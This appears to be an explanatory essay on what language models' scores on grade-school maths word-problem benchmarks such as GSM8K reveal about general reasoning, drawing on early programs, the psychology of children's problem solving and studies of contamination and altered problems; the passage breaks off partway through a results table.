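# What Skill at Elementary Mathematics Problems Reveals about General Reasoning

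## What a score on school mathematics is taken to show

A mathematical word problem is a short text that describes a situation and asks a question, which the reader answers by doing arithmetic on the quantities given. Children solve such problems throughout their schooling. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also give them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The developers publish the percentage of problems that each model gets right, and many people take a rise in that percentage to mean that the model has become better at reasoning in general.

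The view that a school mathematics score shows general reasoning combines several claims, some much stronger than others. The weakest needs little evidence beyond the score itself, but the strongest need evidence that no mathematics test can supply, however hard it is.

Most such scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The best-known benchmark for school mathematics is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that the company OpenAI published in 2021. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the set and printed three specimens. One is about Mrs. Lim, who milks her cows twice a day. She got 68 gallons yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening and, this morning, 18 fewer than yesterday morning. In the afternoon she sold some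 of the milk at $3.50 a gallon, and 24 gallons remain. How much money did she take? The solution has four steps:

1. This morning's milk: 68 − 18 = 50 gallons.
2. All the milk so far: 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons.
3. The milk she sold: 200 − 24 = 176 gallons.
4. Her takings: 176 × $3.50 = $616.

These sums are easy, and the harder part is deciding which ones to do. The reader has to see that yesterday's milk is still there to sell, and that the missing milk is what she sold. The word "twice" doesn't affect the calculation. Marking is much simpler than solving, because a program just compares the final number with 616.

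### From STUDENT to GSM8K

Programs could solve some word problems decades before language models existed. In *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, Bobrow (1964) described STUDENT, a program he wrote for his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It solved algebra problems written in a restricted form of English. One example, written as a single sentence beginning with "if", was to find how many customers Tom has when he runs 45 advertisements and the number of customers is twice the square of 20% of the number of advertisements.

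STUDENT first replaced certain fixed phrases, so that "twice" became "2 times". It then labelled the words that signal an operation, such as "times" and "percent". Next, it split the long sentence into short ones wherever the wording matched a stored pattern, and turned each short sentence into an equation. Solving the equations gave 162 customers. The program treated whatever lay between the operation words, such as "the number of customers Tom gets", as the name of an unknown quantity, and needed no other information about Tom or customers. It did store a few general facts, such as that distance equals speed times time.

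Bobrow acknowledged STUDENT's limits. It read "times" in "the number of times I went to the movies" as a multiplication sign, and Mrs. Lim's milking "twice a day" would have caused similar trouble. It could not solve many textbook problems as printed, though he could usually find a paraphrase that it solved. He also deliberately used "understand" in a weak sense, by which a computer understands a subset of English if it accepts sentences from that subset and answers questions from the information in them. His supervisor, Marvin Minsky, claimed a good deal more than the program's matching rules require anyone to believe. O'Reilly's *STUDENT*, a textbook chapter on the program, opens with Minsky's 1968 verdict that it exemplified "the power of using meaning to solve linguistic problems".

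Hand-written rules dominated the field until about 2010. *Does a language model "understand" high school math?* (Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues, 2024) describes how each system worked within its niche but coped badly with other styles of writing, and how systems were hard to compare without shared sets of problems. Statistical methods and a shared dataset arrived in 2014, and neural networks followed. But the new datasets were predictable. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) reports that on two popular sets, models still gave the expected answer to 60–80% of the problems after researchers had deleted the question.

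Cobbe and colleagues designed GSM8K for the stated purpose of "probing the informal reasoning ability of large language models". They hired people to write the problems, told them not to reuse settings or templates, and measured the similarity between problems to enforce the rule. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. About 7,500 problems are for training and 1,000 for testing.

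Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded those on which the answers disagreed. In a final check on a smaller sample, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. One of the paper's own example problems contains an error. Tina buys 36 cans of soda for six people, of whom three drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five. They drink 22 cans, so 14 remain. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the cans drunk and gives 11, so a solver who correctly answered 14 would be marked wrong.

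Early scores were low. GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, had a baseline score of about 16%. Cobbe and colleagues found that a smaller model in the same family scored four times as high when trained to write out its steps as when trained to give only the answer. They estimated by rough extrapolation that reaching 80% by training on the GSM8K problems would take a model with 10<sup>16</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more than fifty thousand times as many as GPT-3 had.

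In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed eight worked examples before each question, without retraining the models. The models imitated the examples by writing out their intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. This more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest models they tested. Three years later, the best scores on GSM8K were close to the maximum.

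| Model and method | GSM8K score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, trained to give only the answer | 5.2% | Cobbe and colleagues |
| Same model, trained to write out its steps | 20.6% | Cobbe and colleagues |
| GPT-3, baseline | 16% | Strohmaier and colleagues, citing Wei and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | Strohmaier and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8% | Strohmaier and colleagues |
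| o3 | 98.6% | Strohmaier and colleagues |

The last three rows come from a random sample of 100 problems, which each model attempted five times without worked examples, so they are not strictly comparable with the rows above. Even so, GSM8K has reached saturation, meaning the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Nearly 2% of the problems may be faulty, so a gap of a point or two between leading models may reflect those faults as much as differences between the models.

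### Why mathematics became the favoured test

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, attribute the popularity of mathematics as a proxy for reasoning to how easy it is to mark. The problems are well posed, the solutions are unambiguous, and a checker often has to look at only a single number. Nobody can mark a legal argument or a travel plan that way. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, adds that benchmarks in general give every system the same items and take few resources to run again. Researchers probably also choose mathematics out of habit. Strohmaier and colleagues reviewed 213 studies of language models and word problems, all from 2022 to 2024, and found GSM8K in 146 of them.

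Convenience is a good reason to use a test, but it doesn't show what the test measures. In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. The claim that GSM8K tests arithmetic word problems is fairly safe. The claim that it tests reasoning needs more support, and the word "reasoning" can mislead. Strohmaier and colleagues point out that computer scientists use "mathematical reasoning" for solving any mathematical task, while specialists in mathematics education usually keep "reasoning" for work that involves argument or logic. Solving a simple addition problem about apples would not count as reasoning in the educators' sense.

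### Skill and intelligence

When OpenAI released GSM8K, it argued for a generous reading of the scores. The problems are conceptually simple, but one subtle mistake ruins the whole solution. A solver must therefore be able to produce a correct argument and recognise an incorrect one. Any more general AI would also need these abilities, and OpenAI called grade-school mathematics "an ideal testbed" for them. The simple content strengthens this argument, because a model that can add and multiply but still fails must be failing at something more general, such as interpreting the text or keeping track of intermediate results.

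Wei and colleagues give this position some support. They found that worked steps raised scores on commonsense questions and symbol puzzles as well as on arithmetic. On GSM8K, the benefit nearly disappeared when the model wrote only an equation or a row of dots before its answer, or gave its reasoning after the answer. The benefit seems to come from writing out steps in words and in order, which is not specific to mathematics.

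Chollet, then a researcher at Google, separates skill, meaning performance at a given task, from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill depends heavily on what designers build into a system and on how much practice it gets. With unlimited amounts of either, developers can raise a system's skill at a task as far as they like, which hides how well it would cope with anything else.

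Chollet uses chess as an example. No one is born knowing the game, so a person who plays well must have used a general capacity to learn, and would probably learn other things well too. The same inference fails for a chess program, because it gets its skill in a different way. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself is to acquire a broad range of skills. If people only want a system to solve the task, he considers the score exactly the right measure.

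OpenAI compared its system with a small group of 9- to 12-year-olds on a test drawn from GSM8K. The children scored 60% and the system scored 55%. The system had trained on thousands of worked solutions, and it generated 100 attempts at each problem, from which a second model picked the most promising. The two scores are close, but they do not support the same conclusion about what else the children and the system could learn to do.

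Chollet's argument has drawn two well-known replies. The first is that sceptics keep changing their standard, declaring each feat unintelligent as soon as a machine manages it. Chollet answers that this complaint confuses the intelligence of the researchers who build a program with that of the program. The second reply applies his argument to his own alternative, the ARC puzzles, which he designed to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that ARC measures aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence, an objection that could be made to any single benchmark.

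Much of the disagreement is about how a model achieved a particular score. The worked-example result poses a problem for both sides. PaLM, a Google model, saw eight examples and beat a version of GPT-3 that had trained on the GSM8K training problems, so PaLM's skill did not come from training on those problems. But by Chollet's account, the vast body of text PaLM first learned from also counts as experience, and it very likely contained many arithmetic problems.

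### Five claims

People draw at least five conclusions from a high or rising mathematics score. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. The system can solve new problems of the same kind.
2. It does so by representing the situation that the problem describes.
3. Its score predicts how it ranks in other domains.
4. Making it better at mathematics makes it better elsewhere.
5. It reasons in general.

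These claims run from least to most ambitious, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, mathematics scores might predict rankings in law or medicine even if no system ever represented a situation.

A score alone does not establish even the modest claim about new problems, because a model's training data may contain the test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. GSM8K has been on the public internet since 2021, and a model trained on the answers can repeat them. The remedy is to write new problems. Strohmaier and colleagues rewrote 20 published items from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, keeping the mathematics and changing the story, and o3 solved every problem in both versions.

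Solving new problems shows that a system can get answers, but not how it gets them. STUDENT solved problems that were new to it without any representation of customers. In a problem that Wei and colleagues print, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table-tennis game and 25% more in the second 20 minutes, so his total is 4 + 4 × 1.25 = 9. LaMDA, a Google model prompted to write only an equation, produced 4 + 20 × 0.25, which adds a quarter of the minutes to the points. This equation makes no sense, but it also equals 9, and the model was marked wrong only because it miscalculated the sum as 6.

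Such luck seems to be uncommon when models write out their steps. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K solutions and found sound steps in 48, while the other two reached the right answer by coincidence. Still, the written steps need not match the computation that produced the answer, and Wei and colleagues call a full account of that computation an open question. To show that a system represents situations, researchers need problems on which a superficial method gives a wrong answer, or a way to look inside the model.

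The claim that mathematics scores predict performance in other domains is about a population of systems, so no study of a single model can establish it, however closely the study examines the model's workings. A program might perfectly represent the quantities of milk and money in a word problem and still be useless at contract law. The evidence has to come from giving many tests to many systems, and their mathematics scores have to differ enough to rank them. If a test is so saturated that every leading model scores about 98%, the score cannot predict which of them will do best at anything else.

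Even if systems that are good at mathematics are also good at other things, training a model on more mathematics might not improve its other abilities, since larger models with more training data may be better at everything. Separating these possibilities requires an intervention, in which one model is trained further on mathematics alone and tested on other tasks before and after. Psychologists ask the same question about people, and distinguish near transfer, an improvement on tasks similar to those practised, from far transfer, an improvement on tasks of a different kind. Better scores on a second set of word problems would be near transfer. Huan and colleagues looked for far transfer in coding, planning, scientific questions and conversation.

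A successful experiment of that sort would show gains on the tasks the experimenters chose. "Reasons in general" also covers tasks nobody thought to include, some of them unlike anything in the training data. Evidence of general reasoning would have to come from a wide range of unfamiliar problems and take account of what the system had already learned, which is roughly what Chollet asks for. OpenAI's claim in 2021 was more cautious than the conclusion people now draw from the scores. If general AI needs the abilities used in grade-school mathematics, a model that fails at it is a poor candidate for general reasoning, but passing only removes that objection.

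## How people solve word problems

Psychologists usually divide solving a word problem into stages. The solver reads the text and builds a situation model, a mental representation of what the text describes rather than its words and numbers. From this, the solver extracts a mathematical model, which consists of the relevant quantities and the relations between them, and then calculates the result. Finally, the solver should check that the result makes sense in the situation. People can skip most of these stages and still get many problems right, so psychologists have had to look for evidence beyond the answers.

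### Sets of marbles

In 1985, Walter Kintsch and James Greeno published a theory of the early stages of solving a word problem. Kintsch had sketched it in *Comprehending Word Arithmetic Problems* (1983), and Fletcher turned it into a computer program called WORDPRO in *Understanding and solving arithmetic word problems* (1985). According to the theory, readers break each sentence of a problem into propositions, the smallest units of meaning, just as they would with any other text. In arithmetic, though, they use the propositions to build sets. Each set has slots for the kind of object, the number of objects, and whatever distinguishes the set from others, such as its owner or the time.

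Suppose Joe has three marbles, Tom then gives him five, and the question is how many Joe has now. WORDPRO proceeds as follows:

1. The first sentence creates a set of three marbles that belongs to Joe, in the past. Its role in the story is still blank.
2. The verb "gave" in the second sentence creates a set of five marbles that changes hands. A transfer needs a start and a result, so Joe's three marbles become the start, and the program begins looking for a result set that also belongs to Joe.
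3. The words "how many" create a third set, whose number is the goal. Its owner is Joe and its time is the present, so it fills the gap.
4. The pattern is now complete, with a known start, a known transfer and an unknown result. This pattern triggers a rule that puts three imaginary blocks together with five and counts them.

No single word in the problem means "add". In another of Fletcher's examples, Ed has some fish, Alan gives him eight, and Ed ends up with thirteen. The verb is the same as before, but the unknown is now the number of fish Ed had at the start. WORDPRO therefore treats the thirteen fish as a whole made of two parts, Alan's eight and Ed's original fish, and finds the missing part. Unlike WORDPRO, Bobrow's STUDENT did not represent who owned what and when.

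WORDPRO solved all 14 types of problem Fletcher designed it for, each needing one addition or subtraction. It could not read English, so Fletcher gave it each problem already broken into propositions, and it skipped much of the work that a child has to do. It also had no final stage, so it did not check whether its answers were plausible. The program shows that the theory is complete enough to produce answers, but not whether children work this way. Fletcher suggested testing that by checking whether the problems that took WORDPRO more steps also took children longer.

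Kintsch concluded from the theory that children can fail at a word problem for quite different reasons. One child may not know that two parts make a whole. Another may know it but not recognise it in a particular wording. A third may have all the right knowledge but lose track because the order of the sentences requires holding too much in memory.

### Correct solutions to misread problems

If comprehension is a large part of the work, many wrong answers should come from correct arithmetic on a misunderstood problem. Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues (1988), in *The role of understanding in solving word problems*, tested this idea by giving first-graders 18 types of problem, both as stories and as bare sums. Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, report some of the figures. In one story Mary has 6 marbles and John has 2, and the question is "How many marbles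 does John have less than Mary?" Only 27% of the answers were right, though every child could work out 6 − 2. The stories were harder than the sums for 14 of the 18 types, and equally hard for the other four.

Cummins and colleagues tested what the children had understood by asking them to recall problems, before or after solving them, and to supply the last question for unfinished problems. Children who solved a problem correctly also tended to recall its structure accurately and to supply a suitable question. Many wrong answers were correct solutions to the problem as the child had misread it. For example, a child who takes the question about Mary and John to be "How many marbles does John have?" will answer 2. Words that caused trouble included "some", "altogether" and "more than".

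Recall is ambiguous evidence, because a child who gets a problem wrong may later remember a version that fits the answer. Testing recall before the child solves the problem makes this less of a concern. Cummins and colleagues also reproduced the children's patterns of error in a computer simulation by changing only how the program interpreted language and leaving its knowledge of sets unchanged. Poor comprehension alone can therefore produce these errors, although a weak grasp of sets might produce some of them too.

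Small changes in a problem's wording can have very large effects on how many people solve it. Koedinger and Nathan describe a study by Hudson (1983), in which nursery-school children heard about 5 birds and 3 worms. When asked how many more birds there were than worms, 17% answered correctly, but 83% did when asked how many birds don't get a worm. The second question suggests an easier method, which is to give each bird a worm and count the birds left over, so the result doesn't show that the children could already subtract. The rewording may have helped them understand the comparison, or it may have let them answer without making one.

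Adults don't always follow a stored pattern either. In *Semantic congruence in arithmetic*, Gros, Thibaut and Sander (2020) review several findings that are hard for Kintsch and Greeno's account to explain. In one, John has 29 marbles, Tom has 13 and Paul has 26, and the question is how many more John and Tom have altogether than Paul. Adults usually add first and then subtract: (29 + 13) − 26 = 16. The wording suggests this order, since the question mentions John and Tom's total before Paul. But when the numbers were 749, 323 and 746, adults tended to notice that John has three more than Paul, and calculated (749 − 746) + 323 = 326. The wording was the same, so it can't have determined the method. These adults had a mental representation of the marbles that they could regroup when the arithmetic got hard.

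### Two cents less

Some solvers seem to build no such representation. Suppose a stick of butter costs 65 cents at one shop, "2 cents less" than at another, and the question is what 4 sticks cost at the other shop. A solver who sees "less" and subtracts gets (65 − 2) × 4 = 252 cents. But the other shop charges more, so the answer is (65 + 2) × 4 = 268 cents. Choosing an operation from the numbers and keywords, without building a situation model, is called direct translation. Schools often encourage it. Hardy, Douglas and colleagues note in *How Keywords Impact Word-Problem Performance* that children often learn to look for keywords, a strategy they call erroneous.

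The same problem can be reworded so that the keyword helps. If butter at the other shop costs "2 cents more", both methods give 268. Psychologists call this wording consistent and the "2 cents less" wording inconsistent. Both wordings require the same calculation, so any difference in errors must come from reading. Lewis and Mayer (1987) gave undergraduates problems of both kinds. In one inconsistent problem, gas costs $1.12 a gallon at Shell, 5 cents less than at Texaco, and the question is the price of 3 gallons at Texaco. Bestgen (2009), in *Computational requirement and the misunderstanding of language inconsistent word problems*, reports that 13% of the students made reversal errors on inconsistent problems, adding when they should have subtracted or vice versa. Fewer than 1% did so on consistent problems, a difference known as the consistency effect.

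Direct translation explains the effect, but so does a more charitable account that Lewis and Mayer themselves proposed. People may prefer a comparison to start with the new item, as in "butter at the other shop costs…". When it starts with the item already mentioned, they have to reverse it, and sometimes they make a mistake. People who make this mistake write down 252, the same answer as direct translators, even though, unlike direct translators, they tried to understand the situation.

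Mary Hegarty and her colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by recording where solvers looked. In their 1992 study, 32 undergraduates solved four comparison problems, two of them inconsistent, and a third of the students made at least two reversal errors. Students spent extra time on inconsistent wording after the first reading, when they went back to the comparison to decide what to do. Bestgen says that unsuccessful solvers in this line of research looked longer than successful ones at the numbers and keywords, and for less time at the background information that a situation model requires. In the butter problem, that information would include the names of the shops, which solvers need to tell which shop is dearer.

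Hegarty, Mayer and Monk (1995), in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, added a memory test to a second eye-movement experiment. Students solved 12 problems, four of them comparisons, and then had to recall and recognise the comparisons. A student who had read that one shop charged 2 cents less than another could make a mistake about meaning, by remembering the word "less" but thinking that the first shop was more expensive. The student could also make a mistake about wording alone, by remembering that the second shop charged 2 cents "more". Unsuccessful solvers made more mistakes about meaning, and successful solvers made more about wording. This is good evidence for two ways of reading, because a general difference in memory or effort would have led one group to make more mistakes of both kinds.

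The result is less certain for children. González-Pienda, Núñez and colleagues (1999), in *Comprensión de problemas aritméticos en alumnos con y sin éxito*, repeated the memory experiment with 86 Spanish sixth-graders, using a shorter test, and only partly confirmed the predictions.

These studies are also somewhat circular, since they sort people into successful and unsuccessful solvers by the same errors that the two strategies are supposed to explain. Boonen and colleagues (2016), in *Word Problem Solving in Contemporary Math Education*, avoided this by sorting 80 Dutch sixth-graders according to a national mathematics test, which consists of word problems. The children then solved eight comparison problems about shop prices. Even children in the better half on the national test did poorly when the wording was inconsistent and the keyword was "less", although they did adequately with easier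 wording. Boonen and colleagues attribute this to weak reading comprehension and think these children could represent situations well enough.

### The same person, two methods

Solvers switch between methods, so the labels "successful" and "unsuccessful" don't describe two fixed kinds of people. Van der Schoot, Bakker Arkema and colleagues (2009), in *The consistency effect depends on markedness in less successful but not successful problem solvers*, recorded the eye movements of Dutch children aged 10 to 12 and compared the 20 best solvers in a group of 60 with the 20 worst. When an inconsistent problem contained "more than", the weaker children looked back at the important information longer and more often than they did with consistent wording, and made no more errors. When it contained "less than", they did not look back more than usual, and they made more errors. So the weaker children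 could apparently build a model, but did so only when the language was easy enough.

Hard arithmetic can have a similar effect. Bestgen gave 101 psychology students two inconsistent problems to solve in their heads, one in an easy version and one in a hard version. In one problem, a chemistry formulary is 32 pages long, which is 9 pages less than the mathematics formulary. The easy version asked for the length of the mathematics formulary (41 pages), and the hard version asked for the total length of three chemistry and two mathematics formularies (178 pages). The comparison sentence was the same in both versions, but 17 students misread it in the hard version and only 4 in the easy one. Of the 19 students who misread exactly one problem, 16 misread the hard one. An earlier experiment that used awkward numbers instead of extra steps had a similar result.

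Bestgen's explanation is that calculation and comprehension compete for the same limited attention. A student who is keeping several sums in mind has less attention left for working out which book is longer, and falls back on the keyword. If this is right, adding more steps to a test isn't enough to measure comprehension and calculation separately, and a student who has solved one problem by building a model may well solve the next without one.

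### When a story is easier than an equation

So far, language has mostly made problems harder. Most of the 67 high-school mathematics teachers in an earlier survey by Nathan and Koedinger expected algebra students to find story problems harder than equations. Koedinger and Nathan tested this with 76 students at one urban high school and then with 171 first-year algebra students at three schools. The students had 18 minutes to solve eight problems without calculators.

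Each problem came in three forms. In the story version of one problem, a waiter named Ted multiplies his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and finds that he has earned $81.90. The solver has to find his hourly wage. The "word equation" version described the same operations on an unknown number, without the story. The symbolic version was x × 6 + 66 = 81.90.

| Form of problem | First study (76 students) | Second study (171 students) |
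|---|---|---|
| Story | 66% | 70% |
| Word equation | 62% | 61% |
| Symbolic equation | 43% | 42% |

The teachers' prediction was wrong by a wide margin. In the table, students did nearly as well on the word equations, which had no waiter to picture, so most of the story problems' advantage came from ordinary English. The story itself made a reliable difference only when the numbers were decimals. On those problems, students in the two studies combined solved 64% of the stories and 47% of the word equations. Koedinger and Nathan suggest that real-world knowledge may help students see which amount to take away from which.

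The students' written work shows that when the unknown came at the start, as Ted's wage does, they worked backwards on half of the stories (for Ted, $81.90 − $66 = $15.90, then $15.90 ÷ 6 = $2.65). They turned the story into algebra and solved it that way only 5% of the time, and they left 32% of the corresponding equations blank. A teacher who saw only the answer $2.65 might therefore credit a student with algebra the student never used, or might conclude from a blank equation alone that the student couldn't handle the relation at all.

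Working backwards fails on an equation such as 5.8x − 25 = 5.5x, where the unknown appears on both sides, and Koedinger and Nathan do not claim that their simple problems represent algebra as a whole. Stories were easier for their algebra students but harder for the first-graders studied by Cummins and colleagues. The two results still fit well together, because each group did worse on the format it understood less well. The first-graders could all read "6 − 2" but were still learning what "less than" means. The algebra students had mostly mastered the English but were still learning to read equations.

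### Tulips, vases and daffodils

The objects in a problem can also influence which operation people use. Gros and colleagues describe an experiment by Bassok, Chase and Martin (1998), who gave participants pairs of objects and asked them to make up addition or division problems. Participants wrote more division than addition problems about tulips and vases, but mostly addition problems about tulips and daffodils. Vases hold tulips, so it is natural to divide the tulips among them, whereas tulips and daffodils are both flowers and can be combined into a larger bunch.

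Textbooks follow the same pattern. Bassok and colleagues found that the vast majority of textbook division problems involve things with different roles, such as contents and containers, while addition problems involve things of the same kind, such as red and blue marbles. So a student who divides whenever a problem mentions baskets will usually be right. This habit draws on knowledge about baskets, but it can be as much of a shortcut as subtracting whenever the word "less" appears.

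A problem's content affects which method people use, even when every method gives the same answer. In a study by Coquin-Viennot and Moreau (2003), primary-school pupils worked out how many flowers a florist needs to give 5 roses and 7 tulips to each of 14 people. Pupils were more likely to add first and then multiply, (5 + 7) × 14, if the text mentioned bouquets. Multiplying first, 5 × 14 + 7 × 14, also gives 168, so marking only the answers would not have revealed the difference.

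Gros and colleagues use such findings to criticise both the older idea of a situation model and the stored patterns of Kintsch and Greeno. Readers add what they know about the world to what the text describes, so even careful readers can build different models of the same problem, and the added knowledge can hinder them. In an experiment by Bassok, Wu and Olseth (1995), people assumed that golfers get caddies, even though the mathematics might require that caddies get golfers. Gros and colleagues propose that solvers combine their knowledge of the world and of mathematics, and that when the two conflict they have to re-represent the problem before they can solve it. Learners find this step particularly difficult.

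This makes wrong answers harder to interpret. Someone who assigns caddies to golfers has represented a sensible situation, but mistakenly keeps that representation when the problem calls for a different one.

### The captain's age

The most famous example is the problem "A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?" Strohmaier and colleagues report that IREM, a French institute for research on mathematics teaching, gave it to first- and second-graders in 1980, and 78% combined the numbers to give an age. The answer usually quoted is 36, the sum of 26 and 10.

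Verschaffel and colleagues (1994) devised a subtler test. They asked how many 1-metre planks Steve can get from four planks that are each 2.5 metres long. The answer is 8, because each plank yields two 1-metre pieces and the half-metre offcuts can't be joined to make more. The obvious calculation, 4 × 2.5, gives 10. That would be correct if Steve were filling 1-litre bottles from four containers that each held 2.5 litres of water. The numbers are the same in both problems, so solvers have to use what they know about wood and water to tell them apart.

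Researchers in mathematics education call the planks question a problematic problem, because the obvious calculation gives an answer that is wrong or meaningless in the real situation. People can solve a standard problem by applying operations to the given numbers without thinking about the real situation. Direct translation often succeeds on standard problems, but on the planks question it gives the wrong answer of 10 planks.

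Many researchers reject the conclusion that children who answer 36 or 10 don't understand what they read. Alan Schoenfeld, a specialist in mathematics education, called the behaviour "suspension of sense-making" in 1991. On his account, children may know that sheep have nothing to do with the captain's age, but they have learned that every problem in a mathematics lesson has a numerical answer, which needn't make sense. Verschaffel and colleagues call these the rules of the game. A pupil takes a risk by writing "you can't know" instead of 36, the kind of answer the teacher seems to want.

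Kintsch's work supports this reply, perhaps unintentionally. He observed that a reader of a story might wonder why Joe gave his marbles away, but that such thoughts are out of place in an arithmetic problem. If Joe has 3 marbles and Tom has 5, the answer "8 altogether" assumes that they don't own any marbles jointly. Kintsch noted that only the conventions of word problems, not logic, justify this assumption. Children have to learn to stop asking some reasonable questions before they can do standard problems. Those who calculate the captain's age might then be applying a useful skill where it doesn't belong.

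The reply is more convincing for the captain problem than for the planks problem. The captain problem has no answer, so a sensible child has to break the rules by refusing to give one. The planks problem does have an answer, and a child can write 8 without breaking them. The reply explains the answer 10 only if children think it is against the rules even to consider what happens to the offcuts. Some may well think so, but others may not have pictured the planks, and both would write 10. An interviewer could try to tell them apart by asking them to explain the answer or by giving them real planks to saw.

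The reply also doesn't make a high score on ordinary problems more impressive. If children follow the rules so faithfully that they calculate a captain's age, they can also follow them on standard problems, where the rules usually produce the right answer.

### Which problems separate the methods

In the table below, the shortcut is to apply the most obvious operation to the given numbers. It gives a wrong answer only on the last three problems.

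| Problem | Answer by the shortcut | Answer from the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Joe has 3 marbles and gets 5 more | 8 | 8 |
| Butter, "2 cents more" at the other shop | 268 cents | 268 cents |
| Butter, "2 cents less" than at the other shop | 252 cents | 268 cents |
| Steve's planks | 10 | 8 |
| The captain's age | 36 | No answer |

A child who solves a hundred problems like the first two has shown that they can solve such problems, which may be all a teacher wants to know. The correct answers do not show which method the child used, and neither would larger numbers or more problems of the same kind.

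Even an answer of 268 to the third problem doesn't prove which method the solver used. Someone who has practised enough inconsistent problems could learn a second shortcut of reversing the operation the keyword suggests whenever the comparison begins with "this is". Once solvers have such a rule, their answers no longer distinguish the methods, so researchers need either new kinds of problems or evidence from eye movements, memory and written work.

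GSM8K problems can take more steps than these, and some may contain inconsistent comparisons. But Strohmaier and colleagues classify them as standard problems, so a high score on GSM8K gives little indication of how a child or an AI model would handle the problem about Steve's planks.

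## How models fare on new, altered and senseless problems

A high score on GSM8K could come from memorised answers, from shortcuts, or from working out what each problem describes. Researchers have tried to tell these apart by writing new problems, swapping the names and numbers in existing ones, adding irrelevant facts, deleting the question, and posing problems that make no sense. The best-known results date from 2021 to 2024. Newer models do much better on most of these tests, but they still often calculate an answer to a problem that has none.

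### New problems of the same kind

A model that has memorised GSM8K should do worse on similar unpublished problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. People working for Scale AI wrote the problems without help from language models, after reading three GSM8K problems of the intended difficulty. In one problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants a total profit of $24, so he must sell each share for $44.

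The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard, and Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways. They asked 19 people to find the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, and rewarded them for correct answers. They were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k is if anything slightly easier. Two older models trained on text written before GSM8K came out did about equally well on both sets.

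Faulty answer keys could distort the comparison too. For GSM1k, a second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the 689 of 2,108 problems on which the two answers differed. Some of these problems were probably sound, with the mistake in the second solution, but a third is a lot for grade-school arithmetic. In GSM8K, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of a sample after checking. If the printed answer is wrong in all those cases, a perfect solver would score 98.3%. A model could score higher only by repeating some of the wrong answers, which would suggest that it had seen them.

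Two scores can also differ by chance. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a typical problem, its score on *n* problems has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the score will usually be within two standard errors of *p*. The published GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so at 95% accuracy the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,319), or 0.6 percentage points. For a model that scores about 75%, the difference between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points. A gap of 8 points is much too large to be due to chance, but a gap of 2 points could easily be.

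Zhang and colleagues found drops of up to about 8 points between GSM8K and GSM1k. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, whatever its size, as did the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families to a lesser extent. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also dropped substantially, probably because their developers had tuned them to GSM8K. The best models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, scored about the same on both sets.

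Memorised test problems explain only part of the drop in scores on new problems. Models usually assign a higher probability to text they have seen in training, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact wording of GSM8K's test problems. Scores tended to fall more for models that assigned it a higher probability, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models assigned the wording a high probability, and their published training data contains a few GSM8K problems, but their scores hardly fell. The score of Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral, fell a lot even though the model assigned the wording a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned GSM8K's solutions indirectly, from a second model that judged its steps during training. Developers can also raise a GSM8K score without training on the test problems, by collecting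 training problems that resemble them or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on GSM8K.

Even the models with the largest drops solved many problems they could not have seen. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k. Memorisation and tuning inflated some scores by a few points, but most of each score came from skill at problems of this kind. This is good evidence for the weakest of the five claims, that a model with a high score can solve new problems of the same sort. The test becomes less useful with time, because Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest, and models trained since then may have seen it.

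### New names and numbers

Writing new problems by hand is slow, so Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) automated it in *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. Each template has slots for names and numbers, with constraints that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a whole number. The team, most of whom worked at Apple, generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant statement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six models.

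| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
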